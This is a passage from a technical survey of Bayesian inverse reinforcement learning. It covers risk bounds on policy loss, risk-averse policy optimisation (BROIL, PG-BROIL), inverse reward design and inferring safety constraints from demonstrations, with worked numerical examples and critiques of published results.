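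To compare their bound with a Hoeffding-type bound from Syed and Schapire, they evaluated the policies that Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm learned. The averages over the 200 grids were:

| Bound (95% confidence) | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
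| Hoeffding-type | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

According to Brown and Niekum, the Hoeffding-type bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to come down to the 0.94 that theirs reached with one. (Their table calls these figures bounds, but the text calls them average errors, meaning the bound minus the true loss. If the text is right, the bounds themselves were larger by the average true loss.)

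The ratio of 142.59 to 0.94 is less surprising given that no policy on these grids can lose more than 10, because the best and worst terrain differ by at most 1 per step and the discounted steps add up to 10. Bounds of 142.59 and 47.53 therefore contain no information. The formula that Brown and Niekum print also gives smaller figures than their table: about 102 for one demonstration, and about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94. By that formula, the Hoeffding-type bound first drops below 10 after 104 demonstrations. The VaR bound is already about a tenth of the largest possible loss after one demonstration.

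This is a large gain, but the two bounds use different information and assumptions. The Hoeffding-type bound depends on the number of demonstrations but not on what happens in them. Its advantage is that it needs no prior or demonstrator model.

The worst-case bound based on the largest feature gap is a closer comparison, since it at least uses the demonstrations. When Brown and Niekum tried a range of policies on the grids, the VaR bounds were often four times tighter than this bound. That factor is smaller than 150, but it is probably the fairer measure of what the posterior adds.

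### Why the bound held so often

The true weights in this test came from the same kind of distribution that the learner used as its prior, and the demonstrator was almost exactly as rational as the learner assumed. Under those conditions, a correctly computed bound can hardly fail more often than its stated error rate. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) explain the general principle in *Approximate posterior recalibration*. If the parameter comes from the prior and the data come from the assumed model, exact posterior intervals contain the parameter at their stated rate, averaged over many draws. Statisticians use this to check their software.

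The grid results fit this account well. Brown and Niekum ran the walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves about 495 samples. The formula gives the 478th loss for the 0.95-VaR and the 494th for the 0.99-VaR. By the k/(N + 1) rule, the bounds should hold in at least 96.4% and 99.6% of trials, and they held in 98% and 100%. The experiment is good evidence that the sampler works and that the bounds are tight enough to be useful, but weak evidence about real demonstrators, because their rewards are not drawn from the learner's prior.

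Brown and Niekum also tested the bounds on policies they had corrupted by switching the optimal policy for the true reward to a non-optimal action in up to 64 of the 81 states. After one demonstration, the 0.90-VaR and 0.95-VaR bounds held less often as the policy became more corrupted, while the very conservative 0.99-VaR bound stayed accurate. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for the most corrupted policies.

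The drop after one demonstration is consistent with the calibration argument, which requires a policy that depends only on the demonstrations. The experimenters used the true reward to choose actions that were bad under it, so the policy contained information that the posterior lacked. A similar problem could arise in practice if someone designed a policy to exploit gaps in the learner's information.

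The computation is still worth checking, because approximations can ruin the calibration even when the assumptions are reasonable. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods on 100 random 8×8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They counted how often a state's true reward fell inside each method's 90% interval. It did so 89% of the time for a modern MCMC method, 52% for an older and faster approximation, and 90% for the new approximation they propose. A VaR bound computed from the older approximation's posterior would be misleadingly tight.

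Cai and colleagues suggest correcting such cases by simulating many data sets from the prior, measuring how much too narrow the approximate intervals are, and widening them accordingly. In a simple example where they had deliberately shrunk the posterior to a third of its proper width, one version of the procedure gave a correction factor of 3.08. The correction is relative to the assumed prior, so it can fix errors in computing the posterior but not errors in the prior itself.

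### Ranking three drivers

In Brown and Niekum's driving test, the feature-gap bound ranked the only collision-free policy last. The test had no random true reward to recover. Brown and Niekum computed VaR bounds for the same three policies from the same single 100-step demonstration. The last column ranks the policies as the collision counts would suggest, and Brown and Niekum treat that ranking as correct.

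| Policy | Collisions | Feature-gap bound | 0.95-VaR bound | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 | 3 |

The VaR bound ranked all three correctly because it uses the demonstrator's individual choices, which the feature-gap bound does not use. Each time the demonstrator swerves around a car, reward functions that give no weight to collisions lose posterior probability, including the lanes-only reward that made the cautious driver look worst.

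Averaged over 20 repetitions, the gap between the first two policies is modest (0.85 against 1.09). One demonstration showed that collisions are bad but did not establish how much the lanes matter, so even the cautious policy has a sizeable bound. The comparison is still more persuasive than the grid results in one respect, because Brown and Niekum designed the driver's behaviour by hand instead of drawing its reward from the prior.

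### When the demonstrator slips

The assumed value of β is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Brown and Niekum computed the bound for several values of β, again using the grids, but with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the feature-gap bound. At β = 50, the bound was often below the true loss.

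Raising β always made the bound smaller in this experiment, so a user who chose β only by the tightness of the bound would have picked the value that failed. A β of 50 is not unusual, since Brown and Niekum report that earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for demonstrations from a good policy.

In the fork example, the demonstrator makes a wrong move roughly 15% of the time. At β = 50, however, an action whose value is only 0.1 below the best has less than 1% of the best action's probability, so the record looks nearly impossible under the true reward. Reward functions under which the slips were good moves explain the record much better, and the posterior concentrates on them. The sampled losses then agree closely with one another, but they are all computed under the wrong rewards.

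Brown and Niekum's implementation may make this worse by removing duplicate state–action pairs. They remove them because they found that frequently repeated pairs could dominate the likelihood. But if a demonstrator turns left in some state ten times and right once by mistake, the learner then counts each action once and loses the repetition that would have exposed the mistake.

Tests with a stopping rule are more encouraging. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) has a robot stop asking for demonstrations when the VaR bound drops below a threshold. The paper rescales the loss so that 0 is the best policy and 1 is a policy that acts at random, which lets a demonstrator set the threshold as a percentage. In simulation, the robot's decisions stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations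 were suboptimal. The rate of stopping too early, the dangerous error, stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal.

Trinh and colleagues also tried the rule, with a threshold of 0.3, with 11 people who gave demonstrations in a grid world and a driving task. The robot stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid world and 25% in the driving task, well before two simpler stopping rules did, even though 14% and 8% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5, not significantly better than the policies from the simpler rules. Ratings measure whether people liked the policy, and a participant can like a policy whose loss is above the bound. Still, the study provides evidence from human demonstrators, which the original grid experiments did not.

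Brown and Niekum left the choice of β to future work, and Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating it in a calibration session before the demonstrations begin. Adjusting β cannot correct for other ways a demonstrator can depart from the model, such as systematic biases.

### What the 95% refers to

A statement such as "with 95% confidence, the 0.95-VaR of the loss is at most 0.94" contains two probabilities. The confidence level means that if the learner drew many fresh batches of samples from the same posterior, the algorithm's bound would be at or above the posterior's true VaR in about 95% of them. The VaR level means that reward functions holding at least 95% of the posterior probability give a loss no greater than the VaR. Neither probability accounts for possible errors in the prior, the demonstrator model, the features or the transition function.

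The binomial calculation behind the sampling confidence assumes that the samples are independent and that the policy was chosen before they were drawn. Consecutive steps of a random walk are close together, so Brown and Niekum keep only every 20th. If a learner computes the bound for a hundred policies from the same 1,000 samples and keeps the policy with the lowest bound, it will tend to select one whose bound is too low by chance. Brown and Niekum's procedure of adjusting a policy state by state to reduce its VaR has the same problem. A fresh batch of samples for the final policy would remove this problem but require more planning.

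The probability over rewards is also easy to misread when there is one robot and one true reward. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to applied Bayesian statistics, warns that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, "not for any single parameter value". Suppose the posterior probability that the tile is expensive is 0.04, and the tile is in fact expensive for 4% of robots. The short route's 0.95-VaR is then 0. This bound holds for 96% of robots, which meets the 95% target, but it is too low by 16 for the other 4%.

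If the true frequencies differ from the prior, even the average is no longer meaningful. In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) show that posterior intervals can mislead when the analyst's prior does not match the process that produced the parameters. They recommend the stronger requirement that an interval cover the true parameter value often enough, whatever that value is. An interval that meets this requirement is valid under any prior, as long as the model of the data is correct.

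Abbeel and Ng's PAC guarantee meets a requirement of this kind because it holds for each reward in its class. Brown and Niekum's bound does not, and they do not claim that it does. Liu and colleagues widen Bayesian regions until they meet such a requirement, a procedure they tested on regression models. Applying it to rewards would make the VaR bound less dependent on the prior, but the bound would still rely on the model of the demonstrator, and the wider regions would make it somewhat looser.

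An engineer with one demonstration can use a bound of 0.94 that depends on a prior and a value of β, or a bound of over 100 that depends on neither but rules nothing out. The first is more useful, provided the engineer treats it as conditional on the prior and β, and recomputes it for several values of β. In the noisy grid test, recomputing the bound would have shown it shrinking as β rose, even though the demonstrations stayed the same.

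## Choosing a policy that gives up some return for protection

A bound on policy loss can guide the search for a less risky policy as well as evaluate an existing one. Brown and Niekum used one in the state-by-state search that kept their agent off the red cells. They started from the policy for the most likely reward function, tried changing the action in each state, and kept the single change that lowered the 0.99-VaR most. They repeated this until no change lowered it further.

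This kind of search can easily get stuck, because a detour may require new actions in several states at once, and any one of them alone might make the robot walk in circles. Minimising VaR exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. VaR also doesn't measure the average, so the policy with the lowest VaR may perform poorly most of the time.

### Weighing the average against the tail

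Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which Brown and colleagues published in 2020, replaces VaR with CVaR and adds the average. It looks for the policy π that maximises

λ · E[V(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[V(π, R)]

R ranges over the posterior, and the user sets λ between 0 and 1. Both terms are returns, so the CVaR here averages the lowest ones. At λ = 1, the learner follows the best policy for the mean reward, while at λ = 0 it considers only the lowest returns.

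At the robot's fork, the red tile gives a reward of −1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The short route returns −4.9 on average and −22 in the worst tenth of cases, while the long route always returns −6. The short route scores −4.9λ − 22(1 − λ), which is better than −6 only if λ is above about 0.94. If the robot uses policy losses instead, where lower scores are better, the short route scores better than the long route only if λ is above about 0.92.

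| λ | Short route, return | Long route, return | Short route, loss | Long route, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22 | −6 | 16 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −13.5 | −6 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | −6.6 | −6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.93 | −6.1 | −6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | −4.9 | −6 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

At λ = 0.93 the two criteria favor different policies. The long route has a steady return, but it loses 3 unnecessarily whenever the tile's penalty turns out to be low, and only the loss columns include that 3.

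Below the threshold, the robot gives up 1.1 of average return, roughly one extra step per trip, and its return in the worst tenth rises from −22 to −6. Above the threshold, it skips the extra step and its return in the worst tenth is −22. No value of λ produces behavior between these two, so moving λ from 0 to 0.9 does not change what the robot does.

A user who sets λ above the threshold of 0.94, so that the robot crosses the tile, need not be reckless. The average already includes the 10% posterior probability that the tile carries a high penalty, and the CVaR term counts that possibility again. The robot therefore evaluates the short route as if the probability were 1 − 0.9λ. This is about 16% at the threshold, not far above the posterior's 10%. At λ = 0.5 it is 55%, so weighting the two terms equally makes the robot very cautious.

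The threshold also depends on the evidence. If the probability of the high-penalty tile falls to 0.04, the short route is better for any λ above 0.67. Below a probability of about 0.016, it is better at every λ. The choice of λ therefore matters most when the demonstrations leave the most uncertainty.

### Finding the best policy

If a learner mixes two policies, the CVaR of the mixture's return is at least the average of the two separate CVaRs, which is not always true of VaR. A search that keeps improving the CVaR objective therefore cannot get stuck at a poor policy.

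Brown and colleagues use this to turn the problem into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. They describe a policy by its occupancies u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of u(s, a)R(s, a), which is linear in u. The occupancies must be non-negative and consistent with the transition function, so for every state s

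Σ_a u(s, a) = S₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} u(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

In words, visits to a state come either from starting there or from arriving there. The tail needs one more variable, σ, because for any risk level α

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) )

For the short route, with α = 0.9, we can try σ = −3. The return falls short of −3 by 19 with probability 0.1, so the average shortfall is 1.9. Dividing by 1 − α = 0.1 gives 19, and −3 − 19 = −22, as before. The solver finds the best u and σ together. The policy then takes each action with probability equal to its share of the state's occupancy.

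On a laptop, a 60×60 grid with 3,600 states took about 119 seconds. That excludes the time needed to sample the posterior.

The best policy is often randomised. If the robot at the fork can randomise and minimises only the tail of its policy loss, it should cross the red tile on 3 trips out of 19. Its expected loss is then about 2.5 whichever penalty is true, slightly below the long route's worst case of 3. It keeps this mixture for every λ up to 0.94. The 0.92 threshold applies only if the robot must commit to one route.

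BROIL protects against a wrong reward function but not against a bad run, because it averages over chance, including the policy's own random choices, before it evaluates the tail. If the tile's true penalty is 20, the robot still loses 16 on about one trip in six. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite approach, which trains a language model to improve the fraction of its responses that a learned reward model scores lowest. That can prevent rare bad responses, but it cannot help if the reward model gives a bad response a high score.

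The machine-replacement test in Brown and colleagues' paper also produced policies that randomize between actions. A factory can replace a machine's parts at a known typical cost or do nothing. Doing nothing is usually cheap, but the risk of a very large cost grows as the machine ages. The test used four stages of ageing and 2,000 reward functions sampled from the prior, with no demonstrations. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and CVaR over the worst 1%, the policy sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Policies with λ between these values gave up a little expected return for much better returns in the worst cases.

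### Return or regret

A policy can have a low return because the policy is bad or because the reward function gives every policy a low return. To separate the two cases, a second version of BROIL subtracts the demonstrator's return from the policy's return under the same reward function. Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret. It is easy to compute from the demonstrator's estimated feature expectations, but it differs from policy loss, which compares the policy with the best possible one.

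They compared the two versions on a grid with white and red cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The only demonstration stayed on white cells and did not cover the top right of the grid, where the quickest way out crosses red. They ran the posterior sampler for 2,000 steps with β = 10 and used CVaR over the worst 5%.

At λ = 0, the regret version avoided red cells completely. It took more shortcuts as λ rose. Brown's dissertation shows only four policies over the whole range of λ, changing at about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The return version took a shortcut through a red cell even at λ = 0, where it should be most cautious.

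The fork shows how this can happen. BROIL puts all reward functions on a common scale. If the absolute weights sum to 1, ordinary steps carry a large penalty under the hypothesis that the red tile's penalty is small. The long route then returns −3 if the tile's penalty is small and about −0.3 if it is large, while the short route returns −1.5 and about −1.05. The long route now has the lowest worst-case return, so the return version crosses the red tile at every λ. Subtracting the return of a demonstrator who took the long route removes the walking penalty that both routes share, and the robot then avoids red for any λ below about 0.37. Brown and colleagues give the same explanation for their grid, where the return version must account for reward functions that penalize white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more.

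They also compared BROIL with two earlier methods. Maximum-entropy IRL and the linear-programming version of the worst-case approach are both designed to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, and both produced very random policies on this grid. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. The worst-case policy never crossed red but often took a long time to leave. BROIL's regret version did better than either method on expected return and CVaR.

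That result is less impressive than it sounds because the scores came from the same posterior samples that BROIL had optimised against, so no method could have beaten its whole range of policies. The worst-case method was also at a disadvantage because it had to allow for features of either sign, so it could only imitate the demonstrator. The experiment does show the difference in behaviour well, since BROIL's policies head for the exit.

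The tail estimates are also rough. Brown and colleagues discarded the first 500 steps of the sampler and thinned the rest, and their plots show about 300 reward functions. The worst 5% is then only about 15 functions, so the optimised policy probably looks safer than it is.

### Learning caution by trial and error

The linear programme needs a list of states and a known transition function. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their version, PG-BROIL, improves a policy gradually by running it and repeating four steps:

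1. Collect trajectories with the current policy.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward function.
3. Find σ by trying each of the resulting average returns.
4. Adjust the policy to do better, with extra weight on the reward functions under which its return is σ or less.

At λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the objective weights each reward function in the tail by 5.5 times its posterior probability and every other reward function by half its posterior probability. Using many reward functions takes more computation but no additional environment transitions.

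In one test, a simulated robot could go around a grey area or through it. The grey area was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of losing 500. With a high λ, the robot went straight through. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the area, and with a low λ it almost always went around.

However, the policy for λ = 0 did worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR. Setting λ = 0 means maximising CVaR alone, so exact optimisation could not have given a lower CVaR there. Javed and colleagues found training unstable near λ = 0 and suspect that the cause is the abrupt cut-off between the tail and the rest of the distribution. A smoother measure of risk did not help much.

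They then inferred posteriors from a few comparisons between demonstrations and compared PG-BROIL with, among others, a policy trained on the mean reward.

| Task and measure | Mean reward | PG-BROIL | λ used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Steps a robot arm spent in an uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 | 0.15 |
| Hits scored minus hits taken in Atari Boxing | 1.6 | 23.9 | 0.3 |

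In the rubbish task, caution improved performance. The robot had to collect rubbish in a white area and keep out of a grey border, and it had only three comparisons to learn from. Being in the white area correlated with good demonstrations, so the mean reward function gave it about as much weight as collecting rubbish, which left the robot little reason to collect any. Many sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight. A policy that also had to do well under those functions could not get a high return just by staying in the white area.

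For the rubbish and boxing tasks, though, the paper reports the best λ. The experimenters could pick it because they could measure success directly, which a robot that has to infer its reward cannot do. The values in the table range from 0.15 to 0.8, so there is no obvious default.

More recent work makes the posterior easier to obtain in large problems. Bajgar and colleagues infer a distribution over the values of actions, which avoids solving an MDP for each reward function. They then choose the action with the highest mean value minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In their grid example, a policy based on the mean alone crosses a tile of unknown reward, while one that subtracts two standard deviations goes around it.

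The standard deviation is convenient, but it penalises unexpectedly high rewards as well as low ones. Suppose a tile is worth 50 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 15, so its score is −25 and the robot avoids it, even though its value is never negative. CVaR over the worst tenth gives the same tile a score of 0, and a robot using BROIL would step on it for any λ above 0.

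### Safe compared with what

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already faced the problem of choosing a baseline. They treat the reward function an engineer wrote as evidence about the one the engineer meant. If the engineer tests a robot only on grass and dirt, the weight on lava doesn't affect its behaviour, so the posterior still allows many values for that weight. When the robot later comes across lava, it plans for the worst of the weights sampled from the posterior and goes around the lava.

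Their appendix points out a problem with this kind of planning, which is that adding a constant to a feature everywhere can change which plan has the best worst case, even though it does not change which plan has the highest expected reward. If the engineer happens to give one of two actions all-zero features, a worst-case planner takes that action unless the other is better under every sampled weight.

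The planner therefore needs a reference point. If the reference is the robot's starting state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If the reference is the behaviour the engineer saw in training, the robot defaults to that behaviour. The training reference worked best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

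The choice can matter more than λ. Suppose that only the long route is open, that reaching the goal earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and that the robot can also stand still for a return of 0. Walking then returns 4 with probability 0.9 and −6 with probability 0.1. With CVaR over the worst tenth:

| What the robot measures | It stands still if λ is below |
|---|---|
| Return | 0.67 |
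| Policy loss, against the best policy for each reward | 0.40 |
| Regret, against a demonstrator who walked to the goal | never |

Standing still looks safe only if the robot ignores what it would have gained by walking. The middle row assumes that the robot must choose one or the other outright.

The demonstrator is not always a safe baseline. If the demonstrator took the short route at the original fork, the regret version takes it too, at every λ, because copying the demonstrator counts as zero risk and switching to the long route risks wasting 3 steps. Changing λ therefore cannot correct for a careless demonstrator. The return version, with the penalty per step fixed at 1, would have taken the long route for any λ below 0.94.

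### The dispute over caution

Critics of pessimistic planning say that it gives up too much return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that if the designer does not limit the form of the reward, every policy that takes an action outside the data can look equally bad in the worst case.

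BROIL includes average return in its objective, which prevents the most extreme caution, but someone then has to choose the weight λ. Demonstrations are evidence of what the demonstrator wants, but not of how much average return the user would give up for protection against misreading them. More demonstrations narrow the posterior and make λ matter less, but two users with the same demonstrations can reasonably want different policies.

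The same problem has come up in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and compares ways of combining their scores. Taking the lowest score keeps the language model from exploiting a faulty reward model as long as at least one other reward model does not overrate the response, but it can reduce performance. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) adds λ times the ordinary performance to (1 − λ) times a worst-case term, much as BROIL does, and the developer has to tune λ.

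Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, try to do without the extra setting. They replace an uncertain reward r with

−τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

For large τ this quantity is close to the mean, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. If r is normally distributed, the quantity equals the mean minus variance/(2τ). For τ, the paper uses the coefficient that RLHF already has for limiting how far training can move the language model from its starting point.

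This removes a setting but doesn't really justify the level of caution. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients play distinct roles and say they set them equal for simplicity. They also derive a rule from a Bayesian argument, but it has the opposite sign, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. They choose the pessimistic rule to stop the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, which is a sensible aim but does not come from the data.

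A confidence level is another way to set the amount of caution. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, and proves a bound that holds with high probability on how far that choice falls short of the best one. A 95% level is easier to explain than a λ of 0.7, but the user still has to choose it, and choosing 99% gives a more cautious system from the same data.

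The best argument for BROIL is that the user should choose λ. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that sees an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Even if their posteriors were equally uncertain, it would make sense for the car to be much more careful. The choice may also be easier than it looks, because the user can compare policies instead of picking a number. On the red and white grid, the regret version produced only four policies, few enough for a person to look at them all. At the fork, the user only has to decide whether avoiding a one-in-ten chance of losing 16 is worth about one extra step per trip.

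This defence works if the user can understand the options and trusts the posterior behind them. In a large problem, the policies may be hard to tell apart by inspection, and the user must rely on estimates of return and CVaR that could both be wrong. The robot can avoid part of the trade-off by asking the demonstrator about the red tile, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be key. If nobody is available to answer, I would expect an engineer at least to compute the policy for several values of λ and both baselines before deploying one.

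## Inferring what must never be done

If the red tile is the top of a staircase, no finite penalty is right, because a robot that weighs rewards will cross the tile whenever the detour would reduce its reward by more than the penalty.

Suppose the learner watches a demonstrator take the long route at the fork and settles on a penalty of 5 for the red tile. This penalty keeps the robot off the tile here, because the long route replaces it with only four ordinary steps. In another building, where avoiding the tile takes six ordinary steps, the robot crosses it. A small error in the estimate can change the robot's route there, since it crosses the tile at an estimate of 5.9 but not at 6.1. Under the constraint "never step on red", the robot avoids the tile in both buildings.

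Many limits hold across tasks. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring such limits from demonstrations, usually with the reward already known.

Some constraints cannot be replaced by a reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine with two actions, each allowed at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose each at random with equal probability. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value both actions equally, but then always choosing the first action is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

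Adding one shared penalty to the known rewards of several tasks can also fail. If the two actions are worth the same in one task and differ by 1 in another, no single penalty can make them equal in both.

### Shortcuts the demonstrator refused

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the environment and a simple reward, such as minus the distance travelled, but not the constraints. A constraint set C forbids certain actions in certain states. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational over whole trajectories, so a trajectory ξ that C permits has probability

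P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

and a trajectory that C forbids has probability 0. Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted trajectories. Adding a constraint makes Z(C) smaller, which raises the probability of every trajectory that remains. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probable trajectories without ruling out any that the demonstrator took.

In the fork example, if the red tile counts as an ordinary step, the short route returns −3 and the long one −6. With β = 1, the demonstrator would take the long route 4.7% of the time without a constraint, and every time if red is forbidden. One observed trip along the long route is therefore 21 times more likely with the constraint than without it, and two trips are about 445 times more likely.

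If any combination of constraints is allowed, the likelihood is highest when the learner forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints greedily:

1. Start with no constraints.
2. For each single state, action or feature, calculate how likely a trajectory is to include it under the constraints so far.
3. Discard the candidates that appear in a demonstration, and pick the most likely one that remains.
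4. If forbidding it brings the predicted trajectories noticeably closer to the demonstrated ones, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

A greedy choice can miss the best combination, but two greedy additions rule out at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would rule out. With more additions, the share is always at least 63%.

The threshold in step 4 matters more. On a 9×9 grid with 100 demonstrations, a moderate threshold inferred only real constraints. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions fitted the data closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

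Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then found the obstacle, though it marked only some of the obstacle's cells as forbidden and wrongly marked three cells outside it. The missed cells mattered little in this task because the marked ones already made them unlikely to be visited.

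The method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If one volunteer had stepped on the edge of the obstacle, that cell would have been removed from the candidates, no matter how many others had walked around it. The formula for P(ξ | C) is also exact only if each action has a predictable outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes and estimates the demonstrator's tolerance for risk at the same time.

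### Many tasks, one constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as a game in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. One player looks for a policy that scores well on a known reward function while respecting the current constraint. The other searches a class of possible constraints for one that the learner's policies violate more than the demonstrator does. As the players alternate, the constraint comes to forbid rewarding behaviour that the demonstrator avoided.

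If the constraint class contains the true constraint, one of the constraints found during the game leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator. This policy may violate the true constraint more than the demonstrator does, but the excess shrinks towards zero as the game continues. The theorem doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal, but it ignores the error from having only finitely many demonstrations.

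This guarantee covers only the demonstrated task. With only one task, the second player can do well by forbidding every place the demonstrator did not go. If the demonstrator only walks from the hall to the kitchen, a learner that forbids the study will match their behaviour perfectly, but it won't enter the study later to fetch a book. A second demonstrator who walks to the study rules out that false constraint. Neither demonstrator steps on the red tile, so the learner can still forbid it.

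Kim and colleagues show that the constraint can be identified everywhere from one optimal policy for every combination of state and action, provided that the constraint reduces each demonstrator's reward and no policy's visit frequencies are a mixture of the others'. For a 9×9 grid with eight moves, that is 648 tasks. They consider this too strong a goal and instead prove that, given enough demonstrated tasks, the learned policy is nearly as safe and as rewarding as the demonstrator's, on average over new tasks drawn from the same distribution. The number of demonstrated tasks required grows with the square of the length of a run, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

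They tested the idea on ten tasks with different goals, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A network trained on one task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs did not work either. One network trained on all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze.

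### Mixtures of safe policies are safe

The reward each demonstrator was pursuing is often unknown. Drivers on the same road have different destinations and tastes, but all of them should keep a safe distance from other vehicles. Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), needs only the demonstrators' feature expectations and the assumption that every demonstrator is safe.

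In CoCoRL, a constraint is a limit on expected cost. The cost is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights v, so a policy is safe if v·μ(π) ≤ b for some unknown limit b. The proof that mixtures are safe takes three lines:

1. Each demonstrator's policy πᵢ is safe, so v·μ(πᵢ) ≤ b.
2. Take any policy π with μ(π) = Σ λᵢ μ(πᵢ), where the λᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1.
3. Then v·μ(π) = Σ λᵢ v·μ(πᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢ b = b.

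The argument works for any number of limits at once, and the learner never has to find v or b. The points that satisfy line 2 form the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For a new reward, the learner looks for the best policy whose feature expectations lie inside this hull.

In this example, the demonstrators are drivers A, B and C, and the two features are the average number of seconds per trip they spend speeding and the average number they spend too close to the car ahead.

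```
seconds too close
  5 |
  4 |   A           Q
  3 |   |   \
  2 |   |   P   \
  1 |   C - - - - - B
  0 N---+---+---+---+---+
    0   1   2   3   4   5   seconds speeding
```

A policy at P is safe because P is the average of the three demonstrators. If the hidden rule is that the two numbers may add up to at most 6, P satisfies it with a sum of 4 and Q breaks it with a sum of 8. A policy at (3, 3) would also satisfy the rule, but it lies outside the triangle, so the learner excludes it.

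The learner also excludes N, a driver who never speeds and never follows too closely. The data don't show which features are harmful, so a rule that required some speeding would fit just as well. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. A designer who knows that neither feature can make driving safer could add N and every other point that has no more of either feature than some point in the triangle.

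With stronger assumptions, the learner can also identify some policies as certainly unsafe. If each demonstrator is optimal for a reward that is linear in the features, any policy that must earn more than a demonstrator's under that reward has to be forbidden, or the demonstrator would have chosen it. In the diagram, this leads the learner to the strange conclusion that N is forbidden, while Q, the worst driver shown, remains undecided. Driver C speeds as much as A but spends less time too close to other cars, and spends as much time too close as B but speeds less, so C's reward can't favour speeding or driving too close. Unless C was indifferent to both, C should have preferred N if it was allowed. More likely, C passed up N to arrive on time, which neither feature measures. The proof that the hull is safe needs none of these assumptions about rewards.

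### How many drivers to watch

CoCoRL is safe from the first demonstration, but it may be far too restrictive until it has seen more. If the demonstrators are exactly optimal and their rewards are linear and come from the same distribution as the test reward, the learner needs

k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N)

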